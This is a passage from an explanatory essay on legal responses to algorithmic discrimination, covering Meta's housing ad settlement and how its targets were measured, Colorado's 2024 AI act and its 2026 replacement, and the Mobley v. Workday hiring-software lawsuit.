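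The researchers then tried a simpler method. They split the $20 into four $5 campaigns, for Black women, Black men, white women and white men. In most tests, this reached more people in each group than a single $20 campaign with Meta's adjustments. The higher cost therefore comes from Meta's design, and a fair system could avoid it. Landlords could not use this method themselves, because the settlement bars Meta from letting housing advertisers target by race or sex. Meta could split the budget for them, but doing so openly by race would strengthen the constitutional doubts about adjusting results by race.

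Most of the tests had small budgets, and each pair used two different groups of people to keep the ads from competing with each other, so outside competition may also have differed. The exact percentages could be different for real apartments, but the direction of the result is plausible. Guidehouse would have missed such a side effect because it received no information on costs. Landlords would probably miss it too, because Meta does not tell advertisers how the system has changed their bids. This is an example of the opacity that Grimmelmann had warned about in software.

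### Objections to the measure

Meta and the Justice Department negotiated the targets and submitted them in a joint letter, which the court adopted as an order. The public could therefore read the targets, but tenants and housing groups had no formal say in them. A federal rule would normally have required public comment. Meta also proposed and paid the reviewer, subject to the department's consent.

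The private negotiations produced results quickly. Less than seven months after the settlement, the system was ready and Meta had agreed to numerical targets. Public comment does not guarantee a strict rule either, since industry lobbying helped narrow New York City's definition of hiring software. The more serious problem is that the negotiations produced a measure with gaps that outsiders could have pointed out.

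The settlement counts impressions instead of people. Imana and colleagues give the example of an ad that appears once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman. If men and women are equally represented in the eligible audience, the measured gap is zero, although a hundred times as many men have seen the ad. Meta already tells advertisers how many people an ad has reached, so it could have used that number.

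The targets also count every ad equally, however many people see it. Meta could meet the race target while leaving 19% of ads above the 10% limit, and the settlement did not specify which ones. Imana and colleagues estimated the possible effect using about 33,000 political ads, whose size and spending probably follow a pattern similar to that of housing ads. The largest 19% of those ads accounted for almost 79% of all impressions. A company could therefore correct most of its ads while most impressions still came from the ads it had not corrected.

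There is no evidence that Meta did this. Guidehouse's figures are weak evidence against it, since 85.5% of ads with more than 1,000 impressions met the 10% limit for race, compared with 83.8% of all ads with at least 300. But those figures group ads with 2,000 impressions together with ads with a million. Separate targets for large and small ads, which the researchers recommend, would settle the question.

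Estimating race creates a different kind of error. Suppose an eligible audience is half Black and half white, and the estimate is right for 80% of people in each group. If 34% of the people who see an ad are Black, the actual gap is 16 percentage points. The system would count 80% of the Black viewers and 20% of the white viewers as Black. It would therefore record a 40.4% Black audience and a gap of 9.6 points, so the ad would pass.

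Guidehouse defended the estimates by repeating the calculation with a stricter cutoff, assigning someone to a racial group only if the probability was at least 60%. The share of invented ads that met the targets changed by at most 2.3 percentage points. This suggests that the choice of cutoff matters little, but both versions use the same surnames and areas and could make many of the same mistakes. The outside test is a better defense because it relied on the race in voters' own records, and the adjustments still reduced the gap. To get more accurate data, Meta would have to ask its users for their race and keep the answers, which would create a permanent file that could later help someone discriminate.

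### With and without a court order

Meta also extended the system to job and credit ads, which the settlement did not cover. This allows a comparison between a court-supervised redesign and a voluntary one by the same company.

Imana and colleagues ran the hair-product ad with each label, on three audiences. With no label, it reached an audience that was 60% to 65% Black. The housing label lowered this to 43% or 44%, close to the Black share of the eligible audience. With the employment or credit label, it was 55% to 60%, and the gap from the eligible audience was still above 10%. One ad is a narrow basis for a conclusion, but the three repetitions gave consistent results. Meta had the software to reduce the gap further, but applied it less strictly to employment and credit ads, for which no court had ordered a target.

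The architectural approach worked best where someone had enforced the direct legal duty behind it. Discrimination can be illegal in job and credit ads as well as in housing ads, so a legal duty alone does not explain why Meta's housing measures were stronger. In housing, the government had investigated, sued and obtained a numerical target that Meta had to meet or face trial. Ali and colleagues had exposed skewed delivery in job ads at least as clearly in 2019, yet Meta's voluntary measures were still weaker six years later.

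The settlement did much less for people who had already missed an ad. The penalty went to the government, and users received no compensation under the settlement. Because only the government and Meta were parties to it, a user who had missed an apartment ad could not sue Meta for missing one of its targets. She could bring her own claim under the Fair Housing Act, but she would first have to find out which ads she had not been shown.

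The court's oversight was set to end on June 27, 2026, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement* (2023), and Meta had to report its results only while the settlement lasted. The latest results on the department's case page for the Meta lawsuit, last updated in January 2025, are for the summer of 2024.

Meta has kept at least the publicly visible part of the arrangement. ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' policies, recorded that on August 1 Meta's help page still gave advice on rejected ads for housing, jobs and financial products. The page does not show whether the software still adjusts bids, or how strictly. Anyone with $40 and a suitable list of voters could check by repeating one of the paired tests.

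If the gaps have grown again, the federal government is less likely to sue over them than it was in 2022, since President Trump has told agencies to give disparate impact cases low priority. A tenant or a housing group could still sue, because the Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act covers disparate impact. But they would have to prove their claim in court, which the government did not have to do because Meta settled.

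## A direct duty: Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination

Meta redesigned its housing ads because a civil rights law from 1968 already applied to them. In 2024 Colorado passed a law specifically about software, requiring the companies that make and use software to take care that it does not discriminate. No other state had placed such a broad duty on private companies. The legislature voted to replace the law two years later, before anyone had enforced it.

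### The duty of reasonable care

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) regulated AI systems that made, or were a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision" about a Colorado resident. Such a decision significantly affected whether, or on what terms, someone got a job, housing, a loan, insurance, health care, education, legal help or an essential government service. A system was a substantial factor if its output assisted the decision and could change the outcome. The act would therefore have applied to a hiring score that counted for a third of a decision, while New York City's law usually does not cover such a score.

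The act defined algorithmic discrimination as "unlawful" differential treatment or impact based on race, sex, age, disability or another protected characteristic. It thus relied on existing law to decide what counts as discrimination, and added a duty to guard against it in advance. Developers, who make the systems, and deployers, who use them, had to use reasonable care to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable discrimination.

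Reasonable care is an idea from the law of accidents. A driver who hits a pedestrian is not negligent if she was driving as carefully as a sensible person would. Similarly, a company that had taken sensible precautions would not have broken Colorado's duty even if its software turned out to discriminate. A company could also have broken the duty through carelessness before anyone lost a job because of its software.

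The act also required a developer to give its customers a summary of the training data, the system's known risks, and an account of how it had tested for discrimination. A deployer had to run a risk management program and complete an impact assessment at least once a year, and again within 90 days of any substantial change to the system. The assessment had to analyze the risks of discrimination and describe what the company had done about them, much like the impact statement Katyal proposed in 2019.

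Deployers had to notify people before using a system to help make a decision about them. If the decision went against someone, the deployer had to give the main reasons, explain how the system had contributed, let the person correct wrong data, and offer an appeal, with human review where technically feasible. A company that discovered its system had discriminated had 90 days to tell the state's attorney general.

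Only the attorney general could enforce the act, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, according to the law firm Baker Botts (2026). A rejected applicant could not sue under the act but could still bring claims under other laws.

### Standards and disclosure inside the duty

A company that screens tenants can't tell from the words "reasonable care" what it has to do. If it followed all the steps in the act, and any that the attorney general added, the law presumed that it had used reasonable care, but the attorney general could rebut that presumption. Suppose an employer had completed all the paperwork, but its hiring program passed 60% of men and 30% of women, with no good reason for the difference. The attorney general would have had to prove that a careful employer would have done more.

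The legislature also relied on standards that others had written. A deployer's risk program had to be reasonable in light of a recognized standard, and the act named two: the AI Risk Management Framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and a standard from the International Organization for Standardization, a nongovernmental body. A company that found and fixed its own violation had a complete defense if it otherwise complied with such standards. NIST wrote its framework for voluntary use, and companies pay private certifiers to check them against the international standard. Colorado's direct duty therefore worked partly through a professional norm and a market for certificates.

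This saved legislators from writing technical rules, but it gave outsiders some control over a Colorado law. The act referred to the "latest version" of the federal framework, which the federal government can rewrite. In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for removing references to diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework. Colorado's attorney general could, however, have designated a different one.

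The act also used disclosure, requiring companies to describe their high-risk systems on their websites and explain how they managed the risk of discrimination. Employers could have compared vendors' documents before buying. The attorney general could demand companies' impact assessments, but the act exempted them from the state's open records law. A company may be more honest in a document that its critics can't easily get, but journalists would have had only the website summaries.

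### Four kinds of AI bill

Colorado's legislators combined methods that other legislators were also trying. *Resetting Antidiscrimination Law in the Age of AI*, a *Harvard Law Review* chapter, sorts 62 state and 13 federal bills by method and finds a weakness in each of the four methods.

| Method | Example | Closest existing law | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibition | Colorado bill to stop landlords from setting rents by algorithm | Strict liability, which requires no proof of fault | Stifles innovation |
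| Process | Louisiana bill to stop health care providers from relying solely on AI for decisions about patients | Due process | Helps individuals without correcting the system, and does not establish intent |
| Inputs | Illinois measure to keep race out of automated hiring and credit decisions | Disparate treatment | Can shield software that infers race from other data |
| Outputs | New Jersey bill to make employers calculate impact ratios | Disparate impact | Gives companies unclear guidance, and may be unconstitutional |

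Requiring a human to take part in decisions is a process rule, but it may also help with systemic bias. A recruiter who watches a program reject women month after month should notice the pattern, and a court could treat the employer as knowing about it. That knowledge would strengthen a disparate impact claim, but it would not be enough for a constitutional claim against a public employer, which requires proof that the employer intended to discriminate.

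About 82% of the bills aimed at bias regulate outputs, or 94% excluding those that mainly set up commissions. But only a few of the bills that require a bias audit define the term, and the bills differ on what should follow a bad result. Many only require the company to disclose the result, usually to an agency or official. Others forbid the company to use the system, and some give almost no guidance.

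The constitutional doubts grew in 2023, when the Supreme Court struck down race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. The chapter argues that output rules can survive if companies change their software only for future applicants, who have not yet relied on the old version.

Colorado's 2024 act combined process and output rules. An appeal might have helped the woman whom a hiring program rejected for a fourteen-month gap in her work history. The act also required the employer to review each year whether the program was discriminating, which might have helped the women who applied after her.

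### The case against a mandate

Businesses objected from the start. In its *2024 Legislative Session Recap* (2024), the Denver Metro Chamber of Commerce complained of heavy disclosure duties and said that companies had no opportunity to cure a violation. The act did give a defense to companies that found and fixed their own violations, so the second complaint was a little unfair, but a company that first heard of a problem from the attorney general would not have had that defense. Byte Back (2026), a legal blog, lists the other common criticisms as the act's broad scope, the burden on businesses adopting AI, and uncertainty about how to comply.

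The cost would have been hardest on smaller firms. A landlord with 60 employees would have had to assess screening software that it did not write and probably could not inspect. Deployers with fewer than 50 employees could have skipped the risk program, the assessment and the website statement if they did not train the system on their own data and passed on the developer's assessment, but they would still have had to use reasonable care and send the notices. The act had no similar exemption for small software companies, which would have had to spread the cost of documentation over far fewer sales than Microsoft would.

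The charge of vagueness is partly right. A vendor whose program had an impact ratio of 0.75 for women could not have known whether selling it was a breach. A fixed minimum ratio would have been clearer, but wrong for some jobs. Courts have applied the standard of reasonable care to new machines for well over a century, and companies gradually learn from their decisions what it requires. Colorado had no such decisions about software, and they would have come slowly because only one official could sue.

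Opponents also warned that the law could hurt innovation. Vendors might keep useful products out of the state, and employers might go back to relying on managers' decisions, which can be more discriminatory than software's. The *Harvard Law Review* chapter describes a related problem with special rules for AI, which could protect people better from a biased program than from a biased manager. It favors strong rules about results for both.

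The main answer to these objections is that companies had already had years to solve the problem voluntarily. Google's rewritten principles and Meta's weaker correction of job and credit ads both support this. It is a good argument for requiring companies to act, but a weaker one for the particular steps Colorado chose, because an employer can write a thorough impact assessment and keep using the same program.

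### Delay, a lawsuit and a replacement

Governor Jared Polis, who also had doubts, signed the bill on May 17, 2024, but urged legislators to "significantly improve" it before it took effect, according to National Law Review. In a special session in August 2025, legislators postponed its effective date from February 1, 2026, to June 30, 2026. In March 2026, a working group that Polis had convened published a proposed amendment.

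By then the federal government was also opposing state AI laws. The Senate had voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a proposed ten-year freeze on state AI regulation from a budget bill, but that December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court. In the order, he criticized Colorado's act by name, claiming it might force AI models to produce false results.

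xAI, the maker of Grok, sued in the spring of 2026. JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill* describes its argument that developing a model is an "expressive act", so that forcing the company to change its training data and instructions violates free speech. This seems a poor fit for most of what Grok does. The act exempted chatbots that answer questions under a policy against discriminatory content, unless they were a substantial factor in a consequential decision. Someone would have had to use Grok for a task like ranking job applicants.

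The Justice Department joined the suit on April 24, arguing that the act violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. According to its complaint, which the law firm Proskauer quotes, companies that must prevent unequal outcomes have to use race and sex when building their models. *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, 2026) describes the department's move as part of a year of opposition to state regulation.

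A vendor needs to know applicants' sex to test whether its program rejects more women. But it can respond by no longer giving anyone points for an unbroken work history, which treats no applicant differently because of her sex. The department had a stronger argument against an exemption in the act. Using a system solely to widen a pool of applicants, in order to increase diversity or redress past discrimination, did not count as algorithmic discrimination. A company could therefore have favored some groups for a purpose the state approved of.

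The court never ruled on these arguments. HR Dive reports that the court granted a joint request to put enforcement on hold, and that xAI is to seek an injunction or amend its complaint within 28 days of a new law or implementing rules.

Legislators then introduced a replacement on May 1, and Polis signed it on May 14. The Senate passed it 34 to 1 and the House 57 to 6, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). The House had passed the 2024 act by only 41 to 22. Robert Rodriguez, the original's Senate sponsor, also sponsored the replacement. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) attributes the change to worries about overregulation, reflected in the federal campaign and in the European Union's agreement that month to delay its own AI law. The lawsuit probably hurried legislators along, but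 Polis had wanted changes since the day he signed the original.

### What the new law requires

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) drops the duty of reasonable care, the risk programs and the impact assessments. Companies no longer have to tell the attorney general when they discover discrimination. The remaining provisions are mostly rights for individuals, which apply to decisions made from January 1, 2027.

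A company must give notice that it uses automated technology in a consequential decision, and a prominent public notice is enough. If the decision goes against someone, the company has 30 days to describe in plain language what part the technology played. The person can then ask to correct wrong data and to have a human reconsider the decision, "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have authority to overturn it, must look at the underlying evidence, and may not simply defer to the software. The 2024 act did not specify what human review involved.

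The woman with the fourteen-month gap would learn that software had helped to reject her. The right to correction would not help her, because the gap is real and the right does not cover scores or predictions. A reviewer might decide that the gap did not matter and reconsider her application, but the act does not require anyone to count how many other women the program has rejected. In the *Harvard Law Review* chapter's terms, Colorado has dropped its output rules and kept process rules. The act also does not count advertising as a consequential decision, so it does not address the kind of skewed ad delivery that researchers found at Facebook.

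Again, only the attorney general can enforce the law. Until 2030, a company gets 60 days to correct a violation if the attorney general thinks correction is possible, unless the company broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. The legislature set aside $46,190 for the first year, assuming enforcement would take less than half of one employee's time.

Commentators disagree about how much Colorado gave up. PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) is favorable to the change, while DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) emphasizes the loss of the duty to prevent discrimination. DLA Piper's reading is more convincing, since preventing discrimination was the main purpose of the 2024 act. The sponsors had a narrower aim by 2026. In the Colorado Senate Democrats' *Senate Approves Legislation to Establish Colorado’s Regulatory Framework on Automated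 Decision-Making Technology*, they defended the bill as a way to let people learn the criteria behind a decision and correct mistakes without placing an onerous burden on business.

### The position in December 2026

In December 2026 nobody is enforcing either version. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) wrote in May that the 2024 act would not take effect. But the act's repeal starts only on January 1, 2027, so on a literal reading the old duties have been in effect since June 30. This has made little practical difference because Attorney General Phil Weiser, the only person who could enforce them, said he would not do so before the new law took effect, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler.

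Weiser must adopt rules for the new law by January 1, and held a hearing on a draft on October 26. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, asked for at least twelve months to comply after the final rules come out, and complained that the state had not estimated their cost. Weiser's department had offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations". Crenshaw replied that such a statement would not bind future enforcement decisions, which is a reasonable worry because Weiser leaves office in January. The privacy group EPIC and two other consumer organizations asked for stronger rules.

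Repeal has not ended the federal campaign. Sequeira's (2026) *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* reports that in July the administration issued a proposal against state AI laws that still cited Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination. In August the Justice Department supported xAI again, this time against a Minnesota law on software that makes fake nude images from photographs of people (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). A federal court refused in September to block that law while the case continues. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, the court refused mainly because xAI had waited about three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm. xAI has appealed. A state that defends its law can therefore defeat at least an initial request to block it, though the ruling does little to settle the constitutional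 arguments.

### How firm a direct duty is

President Biden's rules for buying AI lasted about a year before his successor replaced them. Colorado's duty was set by statute, which should have made it harder to undo, but it never took effect. New York City's law, which only makes employers publish their results, is still in force, perhaps partly because companies have less reason to fight a weak law.

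The way Colorado's legislators wrote the duty also made it fragile. They gave companies more than twenty months to prepare. Opponents could lobby throughout that time, while no applicant or tenant had yet won anything under the act that they would have fought to keep. Because only the attorney general could sue, his agreement to wait was enough to suspend the duty. Letting rejected applicants sue as well would have prevented him from suspending it alone, but would have made the bill harder to pass.

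Older discrimination laws remained intact over the same two years. The 2026 act preserves every claim under the Colorado Anti-Discrimination Act. Defendants cannot defeat such a claim by showing that they complied with the new notice rules or left the decision to software. These older duties probably held mainly because people had relied on them for decades and could enforce them in court without waiting for an official, and less because they were direct.

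The 2026 act strengthens these older claims in one respect, by confirming that developers as well as deployers can be liable for discrimination under state law. It requires courts to divide responsibility according to fault. Suppose a court awards a rejected woman $100,000 and finds the vendor 70% at fault for building in the points for an unbroken work history, and the employer 30% at fault for ignoring the results. The vendor's share is $70,000, and the act voids any contract term that would make the employer pay it. But the vendor is liable only if the employer used the program in a way the vendor had intended, marketed or agreed to, so lawyers will argue about whether the employer's use qualifies.

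## Liability under existing law: Mobley v. Workday

Colorado's 2026 act confirms that a software vendor can be liable under state law for discrimination in hiring. Derek Mobley is suing one vendor, Workday, under federal statutes from 1964, 1967 and 1990, none of which mentions AI. Workday says more than 11,500 organizations use its software. Judges have ruled several times on who may sue and on what grounds, but by December 2026 no court had decided whether the software discriminates.

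### What Mobley alleges

According to the law firm Fisher Phillips' *Discrimination Lawsuit Over Workday's AI Hiring Tools Can Proceed as Class Action*, Mobley is a Black man over 40 who says he has anxiety and depression. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and every employer rejected him. The legal scholars Yunsieg Kim and Jacob Eisler, in *Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage*, note that many of the rejections came outside business hours, and one came less than an hour after he applied. He complained to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) in June 2021 and sued in 2023, alleging disparate impact by race, age and disability.

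A rejection in the middle of the night suggests that no recruiter read the application, but it does not show why the application was rejected. A program that rejects everyone without a required license would respond just as fast. To prove his case, Mobley needs to know what happened to thousands of other applicants.

### Why a vendor can be liable

The three statutes forbid discrimination by employers, and Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025) points out that Mobley does not claim Workday was his employer. But each statute defines an employer to include the employer's agents. Mobley argued that companies had handed Workday a task their own staff used to do, deciding whom to reject and whom to pass on to a recruiter.

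In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the disparate impact claims proceed on that theory. She rejected another theory, that Workday was an employment agency, and dismissed the claim that it had discriminated intentionally. The law firm Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) attributes the ruling partly to the court's wish to avoid loopholes in liability. If only employers were liable, Mobley might have to sue more than 100 of them one at a time, and Workday would not be liable to him even though it was best able to fix the software.

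The ruling does not make every vendor an agent. A company that sells a spreadsheet for storing applications, for example, has not taken over anyone's decisions. Judge Lin did not find that Workday had done so either, because a judge deciding whether to dismiss a case this early assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true and asks whether the alleged conduct would break the law. Workday maintains that recruiters and managers at each employer decide whom to reject.

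### The 2025 ruling and the case today

On May 16, 2025, Judge Lin provisionally allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action. Under the Age Discrimination in Employment Act, people have to opt in to such an action, whereas a class action usually includes everyone who fits the description unless they opt out. The ruling let Mobley notify other applicants aged 40 and over that they could join. Workday had objected that the applicants differed too much from one another. Judge Lin answered that they were "alike in the central way that matters" (quoted in Mealey's, *Judge Certifies Collective Action In Workday AI Hiring Suit*, 2025) because Workday's system for scoring and ranking them amounted to a single policy.

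This ruling was also based on allegations, and Seyfarth notes that the judge gave Mobley's description of the products more weight than Workday's evidence. The judge could reconsider once both sides had exchanged documents.

In January 2026, Workday argued that the age statute protects employees, but not job applicants, from disparate impact. Two federal appeals courts have held the same, as HR Dive reports, but neither has authority over California. Judge Lin's order of March 6 left the age claim in place. Bussing, in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, thought other commentators had exaggerated the order's importance. In June, the judge also kept claims under California law in the case because Workday has its headquarters there, according to Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*.

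More than 15,000 people have joined the collective action. The plaintiffs have also asked for nationwide classes covering race, sex, age and disability. On November 10, 2026, Workday opposed those classes and asked the judge to break up the collective. The company argues that there is no evidence its AI scored or screened most of the people who joined, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Judge Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027.

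### Identifying the practice and showing the disparity

If the case reaches trial, the first step of the plaintiffs' disparate impact claim will be to identify the particular practice that caused the harm. The women who sued Walmart on behalf of about 1.5 million employees failed at this step. Walmart had let thousands of managers use their own judgment about pay and promotion, and in 2011 the Supreme Court held that the women had not shown that the managers used it in a common way.

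Kim and Eisler argue that software removes this obstacle. A program applies the same criteria to everyone, so a plaintiff can point to it as a practice, and someone can run it again to see what it does. They conclude, contrary to most earlier scholars, that disparate impact law suits algorithms better than the human managers it was designed for.

A vendor can present one product as many practices, as Workday does in its filings. The plaintiffs challenge three features. One compares a résumé with a job posting, another measures how well an application matches the employer's requirements, and a third finds past applicants for recruiters to consider. Workday says that two companies built them using different training data, and that each customer decides which to switch on and how to configure them. If so, the plaintiffs may need to prove separate cases about the features, though that would still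 be far easier than proving a case about each of Walmart's managers.

Next, the plaintiffs must show that the practice harms a protected group more than others. For the hiring program that gives points for an unbroken work history, the evidence would be that 300 of 500 men pass but only 150 of 500 women do. Counting them doesn't require understanding how the program works. Kim and Eisler make this point in response to the complaint that AI is a black box. A manager's reasoning is hidden too, and disparate impact law has always looked at results. Kim and Eisler also cite a study in which language models scored about 361,000 résumés. The scores differed consistently by race and sex, even though the same résumé could get a different score each time.

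But testing an algorithm for bias requires the program, the applications and the applicants' characteristics. Workday says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyze age, because the data Workday handed over did not include it, and gave no opinion on causation. Lawyers can sometimes estimate age from graduation dates, but with errors similar to those Meta made when it estimated race from surnames. Vendors also update their software. If a vendor keeps no copy of the version that scored an applicant in 2021, running the current version will not establish what the old one did. Kim and Eisler's claim that algorithms are always consistent is true of a fixed version with fixed settings, but most customers do not use the same version and settings for six years.

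### The employer's justification and the alternatives

Under Title VII, the burden then shifts to the employer to show that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. The argument that existing law fits algorithms poorly is most persuasive at this step. Pauline Kim, a law professor at Washington University in St. Louis, made this argument in 2017, and *Resetting Antidiscrimination Law in the Age of AI* raises the same concern. If a hiring model predicts at all well which workers will stay, the employer can call every pattern the model uses job related, including patterns that stand in for sex or race.

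Suppose that 80% of past workers with an unbroken work history stayed for two years, compared with 75% of those with a gap. Giving applicants points for an unbroken history then helps predict who will stay, but it also contributes to a pass rate for women that is half the rate for men. The employer wins if a court accepts any useful prediction as a business necessity, but may lose if the court weighs the five-percentage-point difference in retention against the lower pass rate for women.

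Kim and Eisler expect software to make this defense harder because a manager can appeal to an overall impression of a candidate, while an employer using a program has to justify particular features and their weights. They add that a company will struggle to defend a model its own engineers cannot explain. They seem to overstate this difficulty, since courts have long let employers defend a test by showing that people with higher scores do better work, and a company can show this even for a model it does not understand. The employer's records may still undermine the defense if the model learned to predict whom managers used to hire instead of who did the job well.

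Even if the employer justifies the practice, the plaintiffs can win by showing that it refused a less discriminatory alternative. This argument has little practical use against a manager's judgment, since nobody can order a manager to think differently. With software, an expert can remove the points for an unbroken history and run the program again on the same 1,000 applicants. Suppose that 280 men and 240 women now pass, and the scores are just as good at predicting who stays. The employer would have trouble explaining why it needs the old version. Kim and Eisler cite research suggesting that such alternatives will often exist, because developers can usually build many models of similar accuracy for the same task.

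*Resetting Antidiscrimination Law* raises the concern that once every employer uses AI, it will be hard to argue that a company could manage without it. But the plaintiffs can propose a better program instead of a return to human screening, provided that a court gives them enough access to build and test one.

Mobley's age claim is the only one that thousands of people have joined, but it also has the weakest test of the employer's reasons. The employer can defend itself by showing that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age, which is easier than proving business necessity, and it does not have to consider alternatives.

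### Ricci and the Harvard ruling

Correcting a biased program raises a constitutional doubt. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court held that a city could not discard the results of a fire department promotion exam just because it feared a disparate impact lawsuit. The city needed a strong basis in evidence for believing it would lose such a suit. Justice Antonin Scalia went further in a separate opinion and questioned whether disparate impact law is compatible with the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. He reasoned that an employer that changes a test because of its racial results is making a decision based on race.

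The Court did not answer Scalia's question, but its 2023 ruling against Harvard strengthened the doubt, because the majority treated almost any use of race as suspect, even for a benign purpose. A vendor that redesigns its software because too few Black applicants pass might therefore face a claim from white applicants.

There are good reasons to read both cases more narrowly. Harvard gave individual applicants an advantage because of their race, which removing a criterion for everyone does not do. Under *Ricci*, an employer may consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity. Nachbar's *Algorithmic Fairness, Algorithmic Discrimination* suggests separating the decision to reject an old algorithm from the decision to adopt a new one, because the law treats them differently. A company could drop a program over its racial results and then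 choose the replacement for its accuracy. This gives companies more room than treating the whole correction as a single racial decision. But a company that never checks the replacement's results by race may adopt another program with the same problem, and if it does check, it is again unclear whether its choice is lawful.

The constitutional doubt is weakest for the age discrimination claim, which has advanced furthest in Mobley. Courts let governments distinguish by age for almost any rational reason, so a constitutional challenge to race-conscious correction does little to help a company accused of screening out older applicants.

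### The federal retreat

The EEOC supported Mobley in 2024. According to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*, its brief cited EEOC guidance on testing hiring software for unequal results, which the agency later deleted. President Trump's April 2025 order called for eliminating disparate impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". The EEOC and the Justice Department stopped using disparate impact, and in September 2025 the EEOC told its staff to close complaints that relied on it alone.

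Other agencies followed. In December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules for organizations that receive federal money. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had moved in November 2025 to remove it from the rules on lending, and the Department of Housing and Urban Development moved in January 2026 to withdraw its disparate impact rules for housing.

On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department issued an opinion that the EEOC's guidelines on disparate impact are unconstitutional. The department wrote that they "pressure employers to engage in race-based decisionmaking" (quoted in HR Dive). It would keep disparate impact only as a way to "smoke out" hidden intentional discrimination (quoted in Religion Clause, *DOJ Opinion Says EEOC's Title VII Rules on Disparate Impact Are Unconstitutional*, 2026).

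The opinion would change almost every step of a claim. An employer would have to show only that its practice was reasonable, useful or helpful to a valid business purpose, so the points for an unbroken work history would easily qualify. The plaintiff would always have to identify a fairer alternative that worked equally well, whereas under the text of Title VII she needs one only if the employer has proved business necessity. To win any case, a rejected applicant would thus have to design a better hiring program, which software makes possible in principle, but only for someone who has the data.

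Pauline Kim and Olatunde Johnson reply that the opinion misdescribes how the standard of proof works and misreads the statute (their essay is summarized in Legal Theory Blog's *Kim & Johnson on the Constitutionality of Disparate Impact*, 2026). Their argument about the statute is stronger than the opinion's, because the employer's burden of proof comes from Title VII itself, not from the guidelines. The constitutional outcome is harder to predict because it depends on how far the Supreme Court extends the Harvard ruling.

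Applicants can still sue because the opinion does not bind courts, but the law firm Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) predicts that defendants will use the department's arguments. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reports that this puts employers in an awkward position. Testing software for bias may prevent a private lawsuit, but the federal government now associates such testing with illegal preferences.

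The EEOC has since gone further, voting 2 to 1 in July to propose ending the yearly reports in which larger companies count their workers by race and sex, a requirement since 1966. The agency's chair, Andrea Lucas, said the reports may encourage employers to discriminate (Olson and Savage, 2026, *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection*). On October 28 the EEOC withdrew its 2012 guidance on rejecting applicants with criminal records, a practice that can have a disparate impact by race. It has also sent the White House a proposal to rescind the decades-old federal guidelines on hiring tests, which contain the four-fifths rule (Law360, *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*).

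### Why a personal right matters

Mobley's case has continued without the EEOC because the duty he relies on is owed to him. This is the basis of a serious objection to relying on taxes, published audits or codes of ethics, which may reduce discrimination on average but give nothing to a person who still suffers it. A right not to suffer discrimination lets that person demand evidence, an independent hearing, and a remedy such as back pay or an order to change the practice.

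Nachbar gives a theoretical reason for treating discrimination differently from a quantity like pollution. He argues that legal rules against discrimination are side constraints, meaning limits on how people may pursue their goals, rather than values to maximize or trade against others. A company cannot make up for rejecting one woman because of her sex by treating the next two especially well.

The Supreme Court took a similar view of disparate impact in *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982). A state agency used a written exam to decide who could be considered for promotion, and 54% of Black candidates passed, compared with about 80% of white candidates. The agency then promoted enough of the Black candidates who passed that, overall, 23% of Black candidates were promoted, compared with 14% of white candidates. A regulator checking only those totals would have found no problem. The Court held that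 the Black employees who failed the exam could still sue, because the statute protects individuals and the final totals didn't help them.

Nachbar's argument also limits what the people harmed can demand. He thinks unequal results are usually legally irrelevant unless something is wrong with the decision that produced them. On his view, a woman rejected by a program has a right to a fair process, but not to a program that passes equal numbers of men and women.

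### What litigation cannot reach

A right to sue is worth much less to people who do not know that software rejected them, and the Mobley case suggests that this is common. Workday points out that the plaintiffs report the same experience, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a challenged feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This is a reasonable objection to their evidence, but it also means that even people motivated enough to join a lawsuit could not tell from the outside whether an algorithm had scored them.

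Litigation is also slow. By the hearing in March 2027, almost six years will have passed since Mobley's complaint to the EEOC, and the judge will be deciding who can sue together, not whether anyone was wronged. An applicant normally has only 180 or 300 days to file such a complaint, depending on the state. Many people who learn about the software later will therefore miss the deadline.

The money at stake for each person may be small. Suppose an employer hires one in ten of the applicants who get past its screening program, for a job paying $40,000 a year. A woman whom the program wrongly rejected has lost a one-in-ten chance of the job, worth about $4,000 in pay over a year. Title VII does not allow damages for distress in disparate impact cases. An expert analysis of the software would cost far more than $4,000, so she can realistically sue only as part of a group, which is why certification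 matters so much to both sides.

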